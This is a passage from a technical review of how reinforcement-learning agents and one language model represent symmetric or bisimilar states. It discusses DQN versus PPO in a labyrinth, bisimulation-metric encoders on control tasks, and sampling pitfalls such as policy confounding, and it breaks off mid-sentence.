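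Halvagal and colleagues rebuilt the labyrinth as a gridworld. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. An episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps.

Both agents had two convolutional layers, which process the input as an image, followed by two fully connected layers of 128 neurons. The networks differed only after these layers. DQN had one output per action, while PPO had an actor head for choosing actions and a critic head for estimating values.

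One partition groups states that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, which can relabel actions as it merges states. For example, the half of the labyrinth without the goal has 32 dead ends, which are all equivalent because swapping the two branches at any junction in that half leaves the problem unchanged. From each dead end, the agent has to go back to the central junction and then down to the goal, though the first move may be up from one and left from another. The other partition ignores distance and groups states by optimal action, which gives one group for each of the four directions.

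In its fully connected layers, the DQN represented homomorphic states more alike than the average pair of states, and this effect grew stronger deeper in the tree. States that shared a best action stayed near the average. In PPO, at every depth, states that shared a best action were more alike than average in the shared layers and in both heads, while homomorphic states stayed near the average.

PPO's pattern has some independent support. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, note that training a policy resembles training a classifier whose labels are the best actions, and classifiers are known to give examples of the same class similar activations in their last hidden layer. They trained a simple policy-learning agent on a grid with a dozen states. The activations of states with the same best action nearly coincided, and the averages of the four groups were as far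 apart in angle as four vectors can be.

That grid met three special conditions: the agent explored every state, each action was best in equally many states, and the agent visited all states equally often. Zhou and colleagues also saw the effect in a car-racing game, but not in Breakout or Pong. Grouping by action should therefore be clearest in small, evenly balanced tasks. The labyrinth is fairly close to this. In it, 30% of state pairs share a best action, compared with the roughly 25% we would see if each of the four actions were best in a quarter of the states.

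### How far the two partitions overlap

Some homomorphic states also share a best action, so similarity under one partition could be a by-product of similarity under the other. Halvagal and colleagues found that only 2.4% of all state pairs are homomorphic, while 30% share a best action. Of the homomorphic pairs, 62% also share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are homomorphic.

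These figures let us work out how similar pairs would be in a layer that encodes only the best action. Suppose same-action pairs all have similarity $a$ and other pairs all have similarity $b$. The average is then $0.30a+0.70b$ over all pairs and $0.62a+0.38b$ over homomorphic pairs. Same-action pairs exceed the overall average by $0.70(a-b)$, and homomorphic pairs also exceed it, by $0.32(a-b)$, which is nearly half as much.

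The DQN's layer cannot be such a layer, since its homomorphic pairs were elevated and its same-action pairs were not. For a layer that encodes only the homomorphism, the same calculation predicts that same-action pairs would be elevated about 3% as much as homomorphic pairs, which is too little to detect in practice. The overlap therefore doesn't explain the DQN's result.

Action coding explains PPO's results less well. If PPO's hidden layers encoded only the chosen action, homomorphic pairs should have been visibly more similar than average, but they stayed near the average. So same-action pairs in PPO can't all be equally similar. One possible reason is that many same-action pairs are neighboring cells in the same corridor, which also give the network similar inputs, while homomorphic states tend to lie in different parts of the maze. Comparing only same-action pairs that are equally far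 apart in the maze would show how much of PPO's effect comes from location.

### Learning objective or data collection

DQN and PPO differ both in what they learn and in the data they learn from. DQN reuses stored experience long after its policy has changed, while PPO learns from episodes that its current policy has just produced. Either difference could have caused the two patterns.

To test whether learning action values or learning off-policy explained the difference between DQN and PPO, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, Deep SARSA(n). It learns action values, like DQN, but from the actions of its current policy, like PPO. They used a smaller labyrinth of depth 4 with random starting positions, and retrained DQN and PPO there. As with DQN, SARSA's representations of homomorphic states became more alike than average during training, and those of same-action states only moderately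 so. PPO again grouped states by action and not by homomorphism.

This is good evidence that the learning objective matters more than the source of the data, though a change to SARSA's rewards weakens it somewhat. Because the agent learned slowly from a single distant reward, Halvagal and colleagues added a bonus based on the change in distance to the goal at each step. The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged but makes distance to the goal a much more prominent part of what the network has to predict. Homomorphic states are always equally far from the goal, so the bonus may have encouraged the network to represent them alike.

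The study covers three algorithms, and the authors say they did not test other kinds, such as agents that learn a model of their environment. They also have no formal theory that predicts which grouping an algorithm will produce.

Both patterns appeared before the agents reached their best performance. Early in training, similarity rose for both kinds of pairs in both networks. Each network then kept one kind of similarity and lost the other.

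### Symmetry, or only value?

Halvagal and colleagues conclude that DQN encodes the symmetries of the task, but a network that encoded only each state's value would also represent homomorphic states alike, as the single-neuron layer did with A and A′. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) note in *MDP Homomorphic Networks* that homomorphic states always have the same optimal value. They define equality of optimal value as a separate relation. States can have equal values without any symmetry between them.

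This holds even if the agent hasn't found the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) proves that if a policy treats symmetric states in corresponding ways, its values are also equal in those states. The argument therefore extends to SARSA, which learns the values of its current policy.

A DQN outputs a value for every action, and in two homomorphic states the same values may belong to different actions. In the labyrinth this makes little difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, at a T-junction 10 steps from the goal, the best action is worth 0.914, walking into the wall 0.904, and each of the two wrong turns 0.895. In a homomorphic state where the best action is swapped with a wrong turn, two of the four values change by 0.018, so the Euclidean distance between the two states' Q-values is 0.026. At a similar junction 30 steps from the goal, all four values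 are about 0.16 lower, and the distance from the first junction's Q-values is 0.33.

The DQN's outputs for homomorphic states are nearly identical, and the choice of action depends on small differences between those outputs. PPO's actor, by contrast, has to output very different probabilities when the best action changes. These requirements alone could produce both patterns, and they fit the drift toward grouping by Q-value that Albers and colleagues saw in DQN.

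The labyrinth contains states that could separate the two explanations. The goal shares its junction with another dead end. That dead end and the next junction toward the entrance are both two steps from the goal in the tree, so they have the same value if all corridors are equally long. But no relabeling of actions makes them equivalent, because the agent can move further from the goal at the junction and can only go back at the dead end.

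Among the 127 junctions and dead ends, there are 1,112 pairs whose two states are equally far from the goal. In 849 of these pairs, swapping branches maps one state to the other. The other 263 pairs aren't symmetric. If the DQN represents the states in those 263 pairs as similarly as those in the 849, it is probably encoding value. If it represents them as clearly less alike, value can't be the whole explanation.

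Even then, a network could look as if it had learned the symmetry when it had only encoded each place's depth in the tree and its distance to the goal separately. Swapping branches never changes a place's depth, and two places in this tree are symmetric exactly when they have the same depth and the same distance to the goal. For DQN and PPO, Halvagal and colleagues used the average over all pairs as the baseline, which controls for neither depth nor distance.

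A better test would use a task where states have equal values and depth but different futures. The augmented gridworld from Albers's thesis nearly fits, since a homomorphism separates each state from its copy, while a network that tracks only Q-values need not.

PPO's critic also learns values, so if the explanation by value is right, we might expect the critic head to represent homomorphic states alike, but it didn't. The layers it shares with the actor may be the reason. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) argues that an actor and a critic need different information. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest sufficient representation for the actor has two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's has one state for each possible value,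 and an agent that saw only those states could not tell good parts from defective ones.

They then compared PPO agents with shared and separate networks on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Separating the networks made the actor and critic specialize. Compared with the shared representation, the actor's activations carried 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried 48% less. Information linking one moment to the next fell by 96% in the actor and more than quadrupled in the critic. Training PPO with separate networks in the labyrinth could therefore test whether learning values makes an agent represent homomorphic states alike. If it does, the separate critic should resemble the DQN.

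A low score also doesn't prove that a network has failed to learn a symmetry. Van der Pol and colleagues build networks in which mirroring the input only rearranges the activations of each hidden layer. For example, such a layer might have two neurons, with activations (1, 0) for one state and (0, 1) for its mirror image. If these are the only two states, subtracting the average gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible score, even though the layer respects the symmetry exactly.

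Halvagal and colleagues suggest that future work could test for this by looking for a single matrix $W$ that maps the activations of any state to those of its mirror image, $z(g_s(s))\approx W z(s)$. PPO might pass this test even though it doesn't represent homomorphic states as similar.

### CartPole and Pong

The full set of homomorphic states is too hard to work out outside the labyrinth, so Halvagal and colleagues used pairs of mirror images in two other tasks. Because they didn't know the optimal action, they used the action the trained agent chose instead.

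In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Halvagal and colleagues sampled 500 states and mirrored each one. Here both DQN and PPO grouped states by action, representing same-action states as alike and opposite-action states as unlike. Only the DQN represented mirror images as more alike than random pairs. A pole falling to the left needs the opposite push from one falling to the right, so grouping by action should have made mirror images less alike. Something else must have brought them together, and that could again be value, which is the same for a state and its mirror image.

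The result was weaker in Pong, where Halvagal and colleagues used existing agents trained on screen images and flipped the screen from top to bottom. The DQN's representations of mirror images were only slightly more alike than average, and PPO's were no more alike than average. Same-action states were noticeably more alike than average only in PPO's later layers, and most of all in the actor head, as expected, since that head outputs the action.

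The paper suggests that convolutional layers, which look at small patches of the screen, may have trouble representing a symmetry of the whole image. It also cautions that one mirror symmetry may be a small part of the task's symmetries.

### Transfer between Atari games

If DQN learns something about symmetry, it might adapt faster to another symmetric game. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another game for 20 million steps. They ran each combination with three random seeds. The table gives average scores at the end of training, first for agents trained only on the second game, then for agents that had already trained on another.

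| Second game | First game | DQN without → with first game | PPO without → with first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

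DQN improved in five of the six combinations and PPO in one. But most of DQN's gains are small. Only the gain from Space Invaders to Breakout is larger than the standard deviations of both scores, and DQN's one loss is much larger than any of its gains. QRDQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, gained a little in three combinations and lost in two. (The published entry for the sixth contradicts itself, listing a drop from 21.65 to 4.15 as a gain of 0.84.)

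Halvagal and colleagues attribute DQN's loss to the direction of the symmetry, which is vertical in Space Invaders and horizontal in Pong. But they also classify Breakout as vertical, and DQN gained slightly when moving from Breakout to Pong and from Pong to Space Invaders. Their explanation fits only the largest gain and the largest loss.

The advantage also disappeared after longer training. In single runs with 200 million steps on the first game, transfer was neutral or negative. The paper's tentative explanation is that these networks had lost much of their ability to learn new things, a known problem in deep reinforcement learning.

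Earlier studies give little reason to expect DQN-type agents to transfer well. In *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, Sabatelli and Geurts (2021) transferred two kinds of value-learning agent between Atari games, using ten games for each kind, and retrained the whole network each time. Prior training mostly made no difference or slowed learning. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020) reports 111 transfer experiments with three other games, in which the benefits varied widely and depended on the direction of transfer. Neither study compared DQN with PPO, so DQN could still transfer better than PPO even if both transfer poorly.

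*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) compared the two families. In tasks with frequent rewards, networks that learned values by the method underlying DQN generalized less from one state to another than networks trained to learn policies, and even less than untrained networks. This result concerns generalization within a task, not transfer to a new game, but it makes a general advantage for value learning less plausible.

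Halvagal and colleagues describe their transfer results as a correlation. DQN and PPO differ in many ways that could affect transfer, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of representing symmetric states alike. They propose training PPO with an auxiliary loss that makes it represent these states alike. If PPO then transferred better, the case that this similarity helps transfer would be much stronger.

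In a separate comparison, the researchers trained agents on rotated screen images. DQN's performance held up better than PPO's, which they see as consistent with DQN's stronger encoding of symmetry.

### A language model in the same maze

Halvagal and colleagues also applied the measure to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model that they did not train on the maze. Their prompt described a labyrinth of 15 randomly numbered places and asked the model to find its way from a given start to a fixed goal. They then compared the model's activations for different starting places, at the last piece of text that named the start.

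Here they added a stricter baseline, the average similarity between places at the same depth in the tree. Homomorphic places always have the same depth, so without this baseline a model that encoded only depth would seem to have encoded the symmetry.

The prompt's format strongly affected how alike homomorphic places were. When the prompt drew the maze as an indented ASCII tree, they were more alike than other places at the same depth. This extra similarity largely disappeared when the prompt listed the same connections in random order. Of the other four formats, only a list of connections in tree order produced some of it. Places with the same best first move were alike in all six formats.

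Part of the structure that the model seemed to extract may have come from the drawing, because indentation and position on the page already show which places occupy similar spots in the tree. Also, in a tree of this size with the goal at a dead end, swapping branches matches only 8 of the 105 pairs of places, and 6 of those are among the same four dead ends.

The paper raises the possibility that training language models with PPO and similar methods pushes their representations toward grouping by action, at the expense of the task's structure. Its experiment used a single finished model, so testing this would require measuring the same model before and after such training.

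## Encoders trained to match a behavioral metric: a study of 370 task configurations

The DQN and PPO agents in the labyrinth grouped states as a side effect of learning to reach the goal. Other algorithms explicitly train the network to reproduce a bisimulation metric or a closely related metric. Albers and colleagues did this with exact distances, which they computed before training. Nobody can compute exact distances for a robot with a camera, because there are far too many possible images, so these algorithms estimate the distances from the agent's experience while it learns.

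In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five such algorithms. "Behavioral metric" is their general term for distances based on rewards and transitions, including the MICo distance. Earlier studies had mostly reported returns, so it was unclear whether the networks had learned the metric and whether the metric caused any improvement.

### The shared scheme

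An encoder $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns an observation $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$. According to Luo and colleagues, all five algorithms aim for an isometric embedding, which is an encoder that preserves distances:

$$d_X(x_1,x_2)=d_\Psi\big(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2)\big)\quad\text{for all } x_1,x_2.$$

Here $d_X$ is the target metric and $d_\Psi$ is a distance between representations. This is stricter than a pairwise correlation of 1, which would still allow all distances to be twice as large as they should be.

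For each pair of observations, the target combines a difference in rewards, $d_R$, with a difference $d_T$ between the distributions over next observations:

$$d_X=c_R\,d_R+c_T\,d_T.$$

Computing $d_T$ requires distances between the next observations, which are also unknown. Luo and colleagues prove that if the encoder is an isometric embedding, $d_T$ is the same whether we measure it between observations or between their representations. The algorithms therefore use the encoder's own current distances to build an estimated target $\hat d_X$, and train the encoder to reduce the metric loss

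$$J_M(\phi)=\ell\Big(d_\Psi\big(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2)\big)-\hat d_X(x_1,x_2)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the squared error or a variant that penalizes large errors less.

Suppose two observations gave rewards of 0 and 1, and the representations of their successors are 2 apart. With $c_R=1$ and $c_T=0.99$, the values used in most of the study, the target distance is $1+0.99\times2=2.98$. If the representations of the two observations are currently 2.5 apart, training moves them further apart. DQN also learns Q-values from targets that contain its own estimates. However, the proof assumes the isometry that training is supposed to produce, so early targets can be badly wrong.

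The algorithms implement this scheme differently. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues proposed DBC (deep bisimulation for control), and Castro and colleagues proposed MICo. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) introduced DBC-normed, a modified version of DBC. Chen and Pan (2022) proposed RAP (reducing approximation gap). *SimSR* (Zang, Li and Wang, 2022) introduced an algorithm based on cosine distance.

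| Algorithm | Difference in rewards | Difference in next states | Distance between representations | Extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | Huber | formula for Gaussian predictions | Huber | reward prediction, self-prediction |
| DBC-normed | Huber | formula for Gaussian predictions | Huber, with a cap on vector length | reward prediction, self-prediction |
| MICo | absolute | sampled next observations | squared lengths plus angle | none |
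| RAP | corrected for random rewards | formula for Gaussian predictions | squared lengths plus angle | reward prediction, self-prediction |
| SimSR | absolute | samples from a learned model | cosine, all vectors of length 1 | self-prediction |

The Huber distance is quadratic for small differences and almost linear for large ones. A self-prediction loss trains the encoder so that a small model can predict the next observation's representation from the current observation's representation and the action.

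### Where the targets depart from the exact metric

All five algorithms target distances tied to the current policy rather than the ordinary bisimulation metric, and these distances can separate observations that differ only in irrelevant details. Suppose the firefighting robot has two equally good actions, one with a higher reward now and one with a higher reward later. An optimal policy could take the first at red houses and the second at blue ones. The immediate rewards then differ, so the on-policy metric assigns a nonzero distance between a red house and a blue house. Luo and colleagues prove that noise doesn't affect this metric if it doesn't affect the policy. They also use a policy that depends on irrelevant details, like the robot's, to correct Li and colleagues' hierarchy of abstractions. They show that preserving the one-step model preserves the Q-values of policies that ignore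 the discarded details, but not of every policy.

Sampling also adds errors. The algorithms draw transitions from stored experience, much of which comes from older policies. Most compare single sampled rewards, whereas the metric compares average rewards. If two equivalent observations each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, their sampled rewards differ by 0.5 on average, while the correct difference is 0. RAP corrects for this by subtracting the variances of the two rewards from the average squared difference before taking the square root. In this example, the result is $\sqrt{0.5-0.25-0.25}=0$.

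DBC replaces the Kantorovich distance with a related one that has a simple formula for Gaussian distributions. As published, it also measures representations with one distance and next states with another. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that these changes violate the conditions under which earlier work proved that a unique metric exists. The code departs further from the theory by using the Huber distance, which isn't a metric. For points at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, the two short Huber distances are 0.125 each and the long one is 0.5, so going through the middle point is shorter than going directly.

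SimSR uses cosine distance, which can't exceed 2, to match a target metric whose upper limits Luo and colleagues calculate as 100 to 400 in their tasks. Zang and colleagues prove that SimSR's update rule has the same fixed point as MICo, but an encoder can't always reproduce it, because MICo can give an observation a non-zero distance from itself, while an observation's cosine distance from itself is always zero.

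Finally, four of the algorithms rely on a learned model of transitions. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bound the resulting error in state values when we group states with close representations. With rewards between 0 and 1, $c_R=1$, and both $c_T$ and the discount factor at 0.99, the bound multiplies the model's error by 19,800. A model error of 0.01 then allows a value error of 198, which makes the bound uninformative because no value can exceed 100.

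### Collapsing and exploding representations

Because the targets contain the encoder's own distances, errors can compound. Suppose the transition model predicts successors that are always 2% further apart than the current representations. Even with no difference in rewards, each target is then $0.99\times1.02=1.0098$ times the current distance. After 1,000 rounds, distances would be about 17,000 times as large.

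Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong saw such an explosion when they trained DBC on a version of CartPole that gave rewards only when the pole was almost exactly upright, and DBC failed to learn the task. Distances under the metric cannot exceed $c_R/(1-c_T)$ times the largest possible difference in reward, so they shortened any representation longer than half this limit, which keeps all distances between representations within it. DBC with this cap, called DBC-normed, reached the maximum return. In other runs, the representations sometimes all ended up close to the maximum length, so the cap may determine their scale more than the metric does.

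The opposite failure is collapse, in which the encoder gives all observations the same representation. The on-policy metric is zero everywhere until the policy finds a reward, so a collapsed encoder can have a metric loss of exactly zero. A low metric loss is therefore not evidence that the representation is useful.

Rare rewards cause a milder version of the same effect. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that with deterministic transitions, the average distance between two states that the policy visits equals $c_R/(1-c_T)$ times their average difference in reward. If one in 1,000 visited states gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, the average reward difference is 0.002 and the average distance is 0.2, on a scale that runs to 100. SimSR's cosine distance does not remove this problem. Zang and colleagues argue that it keeps states with different values from collapsing together,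 but all states have the same value until the policy finds a reward.

To counter collapse, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong reward the agent for reaching states that its model predicts badly, and train the encoder to retain enough information to infer which action led from one observation to the next. In a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, every method without the added rewards failed. DBC with the added rewards was unstable without the cap but solved the task with it.

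Liang and colleagues instead replace the difference in actual rewards with the difference between random samples from a reward predictor. The samples differ even where no state gives a reward, so the metric can't shrink to zero. But two samples for the same state also differ, so where rewards are absent, the extra distance comes from the predictor's randomness and doesn't show which states are alike.

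### The denoising factor

We can't calculate the exact metric in large tasks, but we can build tasks in which we know what an encoder should ignore. In those that Luo and colleagues use, each observation comes from a relevant state $s$ and noise $\xi$. The noise changes on its own, unaffected by the agent, and has no effect on rewards or on the next relevant state:

$$p(s',\xi'\mid s,\xi,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(\xi'\mid\xi).$$

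Each observation also determines its relevant state $s$, so there is an ideal encoder $\phi^*$ that returns $s$ and discards $\xi$. Observations with the same $s$ are bisimilar.

The denoising factor compares two average distances. An anchor $x$ is an observation that the agent meets while following its policy $\pi$. A positive observation $x_+$ has the same relevant state as the anchor but freshly drawn noise. A negative observation $x_-$ is an independent draw from the observations the policy produces, so its relevant state will usually differ. Then

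$$\mathrm{Pos}=\mathbb{E}\big[d_\Psi(\phi(x),\phi(x_+))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Neg}=\mathbb{E}\big[d_\Psi(\phi(x),\phi(x_-))\big],$$

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}.$$

The score lies between −1 and 1, and the ideal encoder scores 1. In the experiments, $d_\Psi$ for this score is always the Euclidean distance, and each anchor has 16 positive and 16 negative observations.

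For example, suppose $s$ and $\xi$ are independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the encoder outputs a single number.

| Encoder's output | Pos | Neg | Denoising factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $s+\xi$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| $4s+\xi$ | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| $s$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third encoder is as sensitive to noise as the second, but scores higher because it separates the relevant states more. The score also depends on the policy. If the agent always stayed where $s=0$, the third encoder would score 0, so it is risky to compare the scores of agents with different policies.

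A high score doesn't show that the encoder matches the metric, either. Any encoder that completely ignores the noise scores 1, as long as it doesn't give every observation the same representation. An encoder for a walking robot could store only the height of the torso and get a perfect score, even though it would merge states that need different actions. The denoising factor measures whether an encoder merges one known kind of bisimilar observation, but not how far apart it places different groups.

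### Returns with and without a metric loss

The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies to balance, swing or walk. In state-based tasks the agent receives numbers such as joint angles, and in image-based tasks it receives camera images. Each configuration is a combination of a task and a noise setting:

| Tasks | Noise | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 state-based | extra random numbers, 10 settings | 200 |
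| 6 state-based | extra random numbers mixed with the real ones by a random matrix, 5 settings | 30 |
| 14 image-based | 6 backgrounds: plain, photographs, videos or random pixels | 84 |
| 14 image-based | 4 photograph and video settings, with new backgrounds in testing | 56 |

In the image-based tasks, the background makes up between 92.6% and 99.7% of the pixels.

Luo and colleagues built all five algorithms on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and Q-values together. Their two baselines were plain SAC and DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC but has no metric loss. To focus on metric learning, they removed some components from the original methods, including DBC-normed's extra rewards for exploration.

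SimSR was best in most state-based tasks, on both return and denoising factor, and RAP was best in most image-based ones. DBC, a common point of comparison in this research, performed worst overall. The two baselines did well enough to show that a metric loss does not guarantee an advantage. The table shows returns averaged across tasks, where the maximum return per task is 1,000. The first and last columns are for state-based tasks with the strongest noise, and the middle column is for tasks with color photographs as backgrounds.

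| Method | 20 state-based tasks | 14 image-based tasks | 6 state-based tasks, without → with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSR | 843 | 625 | 776 → 772 |
| DBC-normed | 642 | 543 | 520 → 570 |
| MICo | 552 | 675 | 411 → 516 |
| DeepMDP | 506 | 623 | 364 → 790 |
| SAC | 502 | 597 | 435 → 546 |
| RAP | 469 | 706 | 399 → 491 |
| DBC | 304 | 444 | 226 → 312 |

The last column weakens the evidence that SimSR leads because of metric learning. With layer normalization, DeepMDP does slightly better than SimSR on these six tasks without any metric loss. In one, turning an object with a finger, its return rises from 168 to 926. Layer normalization subtracts the average over neurons from each representation, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling. The image encoders already had it, but most of the state-based ones did not, whereas SimSR normalizes its vectors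 by design.

Self-prediction was the other main contributor to performance. When Luo and colleagues removed it from a basic version of SimSR, performance dropped considerably. DeepMDP and SimSR, which both use self-prediction, were also the most robust when a random matrix mixed the noise with the relevant numbers.

RAP's success with images is even weaker evidence about the metric. RAP and MICo measure the distance between two representations as the average of their squared lengths plus $\beta$ times the angle between them. RAP's published settings use $\beta=10^{-6}$, which, as Luo and colleagues note, almost disables metric learning. The angle adds almost nothing to the distance, and layer normalization gives all vectors roughly the same length, at least early in training, so the distance is nearly the same for every pair of observations. MICo would also be ahead of RAP in the table without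 one task, reaching for a target with a jointed arm, where RAP scored 942 and MICo 229.

The choice of noise also affects how to judge earlier claims. Many papers tested their methods on grayscale video backgrounds, but for SAC and DeepMDP these were not much harder than plain backgrounds. SAC's performance also dropped little on unseen videos. Random pixels were the hardest background, and every method had difficulty with unseen photographs.

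### The metric loss on its own

In all these agents, several losses shape the encoder at once. To separate their effects, Luo and colleagues used data collected by a SAC agent to train a second encoder that did not affect the agent's behavior. They could then train this encoder with the metric loss alone, self-prediction alone, or both, and compare denoising factors on data from the same kind of agent.

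In the six state-based tasks, the metric losses alone filtered out some of the noise, but less than self-prediction alone did. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not help. Layer normalization helped self-prediction substantially and the metric losses only modestly. MICo's score stayed low, as we would expect, because its distance between two exactly equivalent observations can be greater than zero.

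A metric-trained agent's higher return is therefore poor evidence that its representation matches the metric. Self-prediction or normalization may have produced the gain, and an agent can succeed while its metric loss is almost inactive, as happened with RAP. The experiment doesn't prove that the metric losses failed to arrange states correctly, because the denoising factor doesn't measure how states are spaced. Testing that would require correlating distances in the representation with the exact metric across pairs of states, in tasks small enough to compute it.

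### Newer methods and the limits of self-prediction

One possible response is that the algorithms use the wrong distance between representations. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, let a small network choose the distance for each pair:

$$\delta(z,z')=\sqrt{(z-z')^{\mathsf T}\,G(z,z')\,(z-z')}.$$

The matrix $G$ stretches some directions more than others and always gives different representations a positive distance. Substituting this distance into several existing algorithms substantially improved their final returns in image-based control tasks. Roh and colleagues restrict the form of the distance because an unrestricted network could learn to output the right targets by itself, leaving the encoder almost untrained. The restriction reduces this risk, but it also means that a perfect fit to the target would not make Euclidean distances in the layer match the metric. A researcher would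 have to specify whether a score refers to the Euclidean distance or the one defined by $G$.

Freed, Singh and Zadok (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, train representations to be sufficient for predicting the reward and the next representation, rather than fitting distances. They prove that the best solutions group bisimilar histories whenever exact sufficiency is possible. Their method achieved the best results to date on a benchmark with visual distractions. This fits the finding that much of the benefit comes from prediction, although their objective also includes rewards.

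Training without rewards can leave out information the agent needs. Pendharkar (2026) shows this with a deliberately simple task in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*. A patch in the corner of a small image is in one of two states, and the agent earns a reward by choosing the matching action. The patch changes at random at every step, so its next state is unpredictable. When the encoder was trained by self-prediction alone, a linear classifier could identify the patch's state from the representation with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Adding rewards to the training raised accuracy to 100%, and labeling just 2% of the transitions with rewards raised it to 77%.

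The relevant states in the control tasks are positions and speeds, which are largely predictable from one moment to the next, while much of the noise is not. This gave self-prediction an advantage in those tasks. A bisimulation metric separates the two states of the patch no matter how unpredictable they are, because the same action earns different rewards in them.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) removes the reward term from the on-policy metric so that one representation can serve many tasks, and argues that the transition term alone captures a meaningful equivalence between states. Pendharkar's task is also a reason for caution about this claim. Both states of the patch lead to the same distribution over next images, so a distance based only on transitions would merge them, and the agent could no longer tell which action to take.

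## How the choice of states, distance and baseline changes the score

Two researchers can compare the same hidden layer with the same bisimulation metric and get very different scores if they choose different states or summarize the distances differently. Even if they get the same score, they may disagree about whether it is high, especially if only one of them also scored an untrained network for comparison.

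### Every state, or only those the agent visits

In a small gridworld, researchers can include every state. In larger tasks they have to sample, and the easiest states to sample are those the trained agent visits. Luo and colleagues sampled this way, while Wang and colleagues used transitions from an agent that moved at random. The visited states are the ones that matter for the agent's current performance, but sampling only those states can make a wrong abstraction look right.

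Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, demonstrate the problem with a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then has to enter the goal of the same color at the far end. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong goal gives -1, and every step gives -0.1. The agent always sees its location and can remember past observations. One optimal policy takes the upper route after green and the lower route after purple. An agent that follows this policy can forget the signal after the first step, because it can then infer the signal from its location.

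Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The policy creates a correlation between location and signal that the task does not contain. They call a representation Markov if it satisfies the bisimulation conditions in every state, and π-Markov if it satisfies them for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. Location and signal together are Markov, but location alone is π-Markov under the optimal policy.

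PPO agents learned to rely on location alone. Suau and colleagues tested them during training in a maze with a patch of ice that pushed them from one route to the other. The agents' returns rose at first, then fell as they settled on their preferred routes. The researchers also swapped the signal in the agent's stored observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a large effect in the top right cell. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start of the maze.

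A simplified version of the maze shows how this can affect the pairwise correlation. The agent has already chosen one of two routes, each with two cells, and can only move forward. It earns nothing for leaving the first cell. Leaving the second ends the episode and earns 1 if the route matches the signal and −1 if it doesn't. There are eight combinations of route, cell and signal. The layer being compared stores only whether the agent is in the first or second cell of its route, and both constants of the bisimulation metric are 0.5.

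| States compared | Pairs | Correlation with the bisimulation metric |
|---|---|---|
| The four in which the route matches the signal | 6 | 1 |
| All eight | 28 | 0.42 |

A well-trained agent visits only the first four states. Among these, the metric treats the two routes as equivalent and puts the first and second cells 0.75 apart, so the layer matches it perfectly. The other four states lead to a penalty, but the layer merges them with states that lead to a reward. The sample has to include these other states to reveal the error. Switching to an on-policy metric would not help, because with only one action the two metrics differ only in scale.

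Including every state doesn't always make such an error obvious, though. A maze with 20 locations and two signals has 40 states and 780 pairs of states, and a layer that stores only location merges just 20 of those pairs. Reporting the distances for these 20 pairs separately is better than relying on the overall correlation.

The training data also affect how likely the error is. In the icy maze and two other gridworlds, DQN agents still behaved optimally off their usual routes, because they also learned from stored experience of their earlier policies. When Suau and colleagues reduced this store from 100,000 transitions to 10,000, performance on the ice dropped, but keeping 10% of actions random prevented this. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the icy maze, but didn't help in a task where the agent has to collect a key and then open a door.

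### Histories and beliefs

An agent with a partial view of its surroundings needs memory, and its network processes a history of observations and actions. The natural reference for such a network is the belief $b$, which gives the probability of each state given the history. After action $a$ and new observation $o$, the belief changes to

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o\mid s'')\sum_s P(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)},$$

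where $O(o\mid s')$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s'$. Two histories that produce the same belief have the same optimal Q-values, so the agent may treat them alike.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether networks with memory learn to track beliefs. They trained five types of recurrent network with a version of DQN and estimated the mutual information between the hidden state $h$ and the belief:

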